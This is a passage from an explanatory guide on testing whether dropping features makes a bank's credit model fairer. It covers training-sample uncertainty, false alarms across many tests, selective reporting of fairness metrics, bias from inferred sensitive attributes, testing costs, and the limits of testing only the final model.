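This comparison leaves out applicants who would default, so the bank has to look at them too. If removing the feature raised everyone's score slightly, the bank could have got the same improvement by lowering its cut-off. A fairer comparison sets each model's cut-off so that both approve the same number of people. The bank should then repeat the comparison at a few neighbouring cut-offs, since gaps can change with the cut-off even when the scores don't.

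### What the confidence interval leaves out

The interval from 0.004 to 0.076 applies to two particular trained models. It includes the uncertainty from testing them on a sample of 600 people, but not the uncertainty from training them on a single sample of past borrowers.

In one simulation by Rudoler and colleagues, the groups differed on a feature unrelated to the outcome. A model trained on few rows could still pick up an accidental connection between the feature and the outcome, which created a gap between groups that didn't exist in the population. Testing the model on more people could make the conclusion about the population worse, because the interval narrowed around the accidental gap and became less likely to include the true value of zero.

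Suppose the bank retrains both versions on 20 new samples of its training rows, and the change in EOD varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. Combining this with the uncertainty from the test data raises the standard error of a single comparison from 0.0185 to about 0.035. The interval then runs from about −0.03 to 0.11, so the bank can no longer be confident that a newly trained model would be fairer without the feature.

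Changing the random seed isn't enough, because a logistic regression usually comes out the same whatever the seed. The bank also has to change the training rows between runs. Within each run, it should use the same rows for both feature sets, so that the feature is the only difference between them. It should also train on older loans and test on newer ones, as Lamba and colleagues did with data from public programmes, because a feature's effect may not last.

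Rudoler and colleagues' method avoids repeated retraining. It estimates the gap a model would have if its scores matched the true probability of the outcome for every combination of features, and corrects for errors in the fitted model. On the Adult dataset, the gap in average scores between male and female high earners was 0.101 for the fitted model and 0.072 after the correction. The intervals around the two estimates overlap, but the estimates suggest that some of the model's gap may come from imperfect fitting, which more training data could reduce.

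### False alarms

A bank that tests 20 features on three metrics makes 60 comparisons. At the 5% significance level, it should expect about three false alarms even if no feature has any effect. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 95%. The p-value in the worked example is about 0.03, so the result could easily be a false alarm if it came from one of 60 tests.

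The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 60 tests, each result would need a p-value below about 0.0008, and the result in the worked example would be far from significant. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. The bank would need about 335 creditworthy applicants from the unprivileged group and 670 from the privileged group for a single test to have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 0.04, assuming that decisions change as often as in the example. With the correction for 60 tests, it would need about 750 and 1,500.

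It is usually more efficient for the bank to use the 60 comparisons to pick the two or three features that look most important, then test only those on fresh data. It shouldn't conclude that the other features are harmless just because their results weren't significant, since the test may have included too few people to detect an effect.

### Selective reporting

False alarms are unintentional, but a company can also deliberately choose which results to report. Meding and Hagendorff use the term "fairness hacking" for trying many metrics and reporting only the most flattering one. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) shows that such selective reporting is possible even with a single metric.

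In a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, researchers run every combination of reasonable choices and report all the results. One study used this method on models that predicted which low-income people in the US had public health insurance. Nine design decisions, such as whether to exclude race or sex and how to group ages, gave 61,440 combinations. The fairness metric was the largest gap in true or false positive rates between any two racial groups. It ranged from 0 to 1, the full possible range, although most models had similar F1 scores.

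Simson and colleagues then evaluated every model in 28 ways without changing its predictions. For example, they merged all the minority groups into one, left out small groups, or tested the model only on people in San Francisco. A score of 0 is perfect, and for 94.51% of the models, the worst score was at least 0.9 higher than the best. Two models that they examined more closely scored 1.000 and 0.638 in the standard evaluation, but each scored 0 in at least one other evaluation.

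Few banks could manipulate their results this much. The two smallest racial groups together made up only 0.33% of the data, and the true positive rate in a group of a handful of people can easily be 0 or 1. The largest gap between any two groups is then close to 1, and it disappears when the minorities are merged. This probably explains much of the variation. Merging groups is still a realistic way to hide a problem, because the people in the smallest groups are the easiest to leave out.

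Excluding race or sex made little difference in this study. That decision was among the ten most important influences on the metric only in combination with others, such as the kind of model. The most important decision was how to split the data into training and test sets, which accounted for 37.5% of the variation. A bank could therefore easily mistake the effect of an unusual split for the effect of a feature. The study removed only two features, so it can't show whether others matter more.

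The best protection against selective reporting is to publish all the results, as Simson and colleagues recommend. They also warn against using a multiverse analysis to search for the best score. An outsider who sees only the final figure can't know whether the bank made one comparison or sixty, so the bank should write and date its list of groups, metrics and tolerances before the first test.

### When nobody recorded the sensitive attribute

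Most of these tests require knowing each person's group, which many organisations don't. Companies often infer it instead, for example from names or postcodes. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) tested this on COMPAS by predicting race from last names. The disparity measured with inferred race was about 0.02, while the true disparity was more than 0.10.

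Inferred groups contain people from the wrong group, which makes the groups look more alike. If the inference errors are unrelated to the model's decisions among people of the same true group, the measured gap is:

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} \times (1 - e_1 - e_2)$$

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the shares of people in each inferred group who belong to the other one. If both are 20%, the first loan model's SPD of −0.26 would appear to be about −0.16. When the errors are related to the decisions, the measured gap can be too large or too small. This could happen if the bank infers ethnicity from postcodes and the model also uses postcodes.

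Using inferred groups can also lead testers to rank models' fairness in the wrong order. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, random forests seemed to have smaller disparities than decision trees but actually had larger ones. A bank that compares feature sets using inferred groups could likewise choose the less fair one.

Zhu and colleagues propose a correction that infers each person's group in three separate ways, none of which has to be accurate. If the three make independent errors, researchers can work out how accurate each one is from the pattern of agreement between them, without knowing the true groups. Zhu and colleagues prefer inaccurate inferences because these reveal less about any individual. The method still worked on COMPAS with inferences that were only about 69% accurate.

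Independence is a strong assumption, though. A surname and a postcode may both mislead for the same family, for instance after a marriage between people from different groups. Where the law allows, a bank could instead estimate *e*₁ and *e*₂ by asking a sample of applicants to state their group voluntarily, though the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

### What testing costs

The computing time depends mainly on how many models the team has to train. Testing the full feature set and 20 versions that each leave out one feature, with five training samples and three kinds of model, takes 21 × 5 × 3 = 315 training runs. On one machine, these take about five minutes if each run lasts one second, or 79 days if each lasts six hours. Extra metrics and cut-offs add almost no time, because the team can reuse the same predictions.

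If models take a lot of computation to train, a team can first remove whole groups of related features, then test smaller groups only where the removal has an effect. It can also run a random sample of the combinations. When Simson and colleagues analysed only 1% of their results, the estimated importance of the decisions had an average correlation of 0.996 with the full analysis. The rankings had a correlation of only 0.529, so the sample was reliable for identifying the few most important decisions but not for ordering the rest.

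For an ordinary credit model, data and staff time will usually cost more than computing. The bank needs repayment outcomes for several hundred creditworthy applicants from the smaller group, and it has to wait months or years for them. Staff also have to find out what each column in the data means.

Testing needs to continue after the model goes into use, because what a feature indicates can change over time. When the German Credit data were collected in the 1970s, a telephone landline probably indicated a settled household with some money, but today it is more likely to indicate that the applicant is older. A bank that had approved the feature in 1975 would need to test it again, even though its values would still be "yes" and "no".

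### Is it enough to test the final model?

Most of the methods in Chen and colleagues' survey test the finished model, and there is a good argument for testing only that. Applicants are affected by the model's decisions, and a test of those decisions can detect a gap between groups whichever feature causes it. Tests of individual features can mislead, as the credit test and the rent record show. A bank that can run only one test should test its final model, on people like its future applicants and at the cut-off it will use.

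But when such a test reveals a gap, the lender still has to find out what to change. To find a less discriminatory alternative, it has to train other models anyway, and trying different feature sets is an obvious way to start.

Testing the final model against recorded outcomes also can't reveal label bias. If the bank in the earlier example had listed the source of every feature, it might have noticed that the same staff produced both the risk flag and the wrong records.

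The result of a final-model test also no longer applies once the bank retrains the model, so Rudoler and colleagues regard tests of the data and of the model as complementary. Retraining on better data may remove a gap that comes from a small or unrepresentative training sample, but a gap that exists in the population will reappear in every accurate model that uses the same features. A model can also be unfair when the population it learned from shows no such gap, so the bank has to test each new model before using it.

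A feature has no fixed effect on fairness, which is a more basic objection to testing features. Savings, for example, made the loan model fairer or less fair depending on whether the model already used group membership. This limits how far a bank can reuse its results. A finding that a feature widens the gap holds for a particular combination of features, model, cut-off and applicants, so a bank can't keep a permanent list of approved features or borrow one from another lender.
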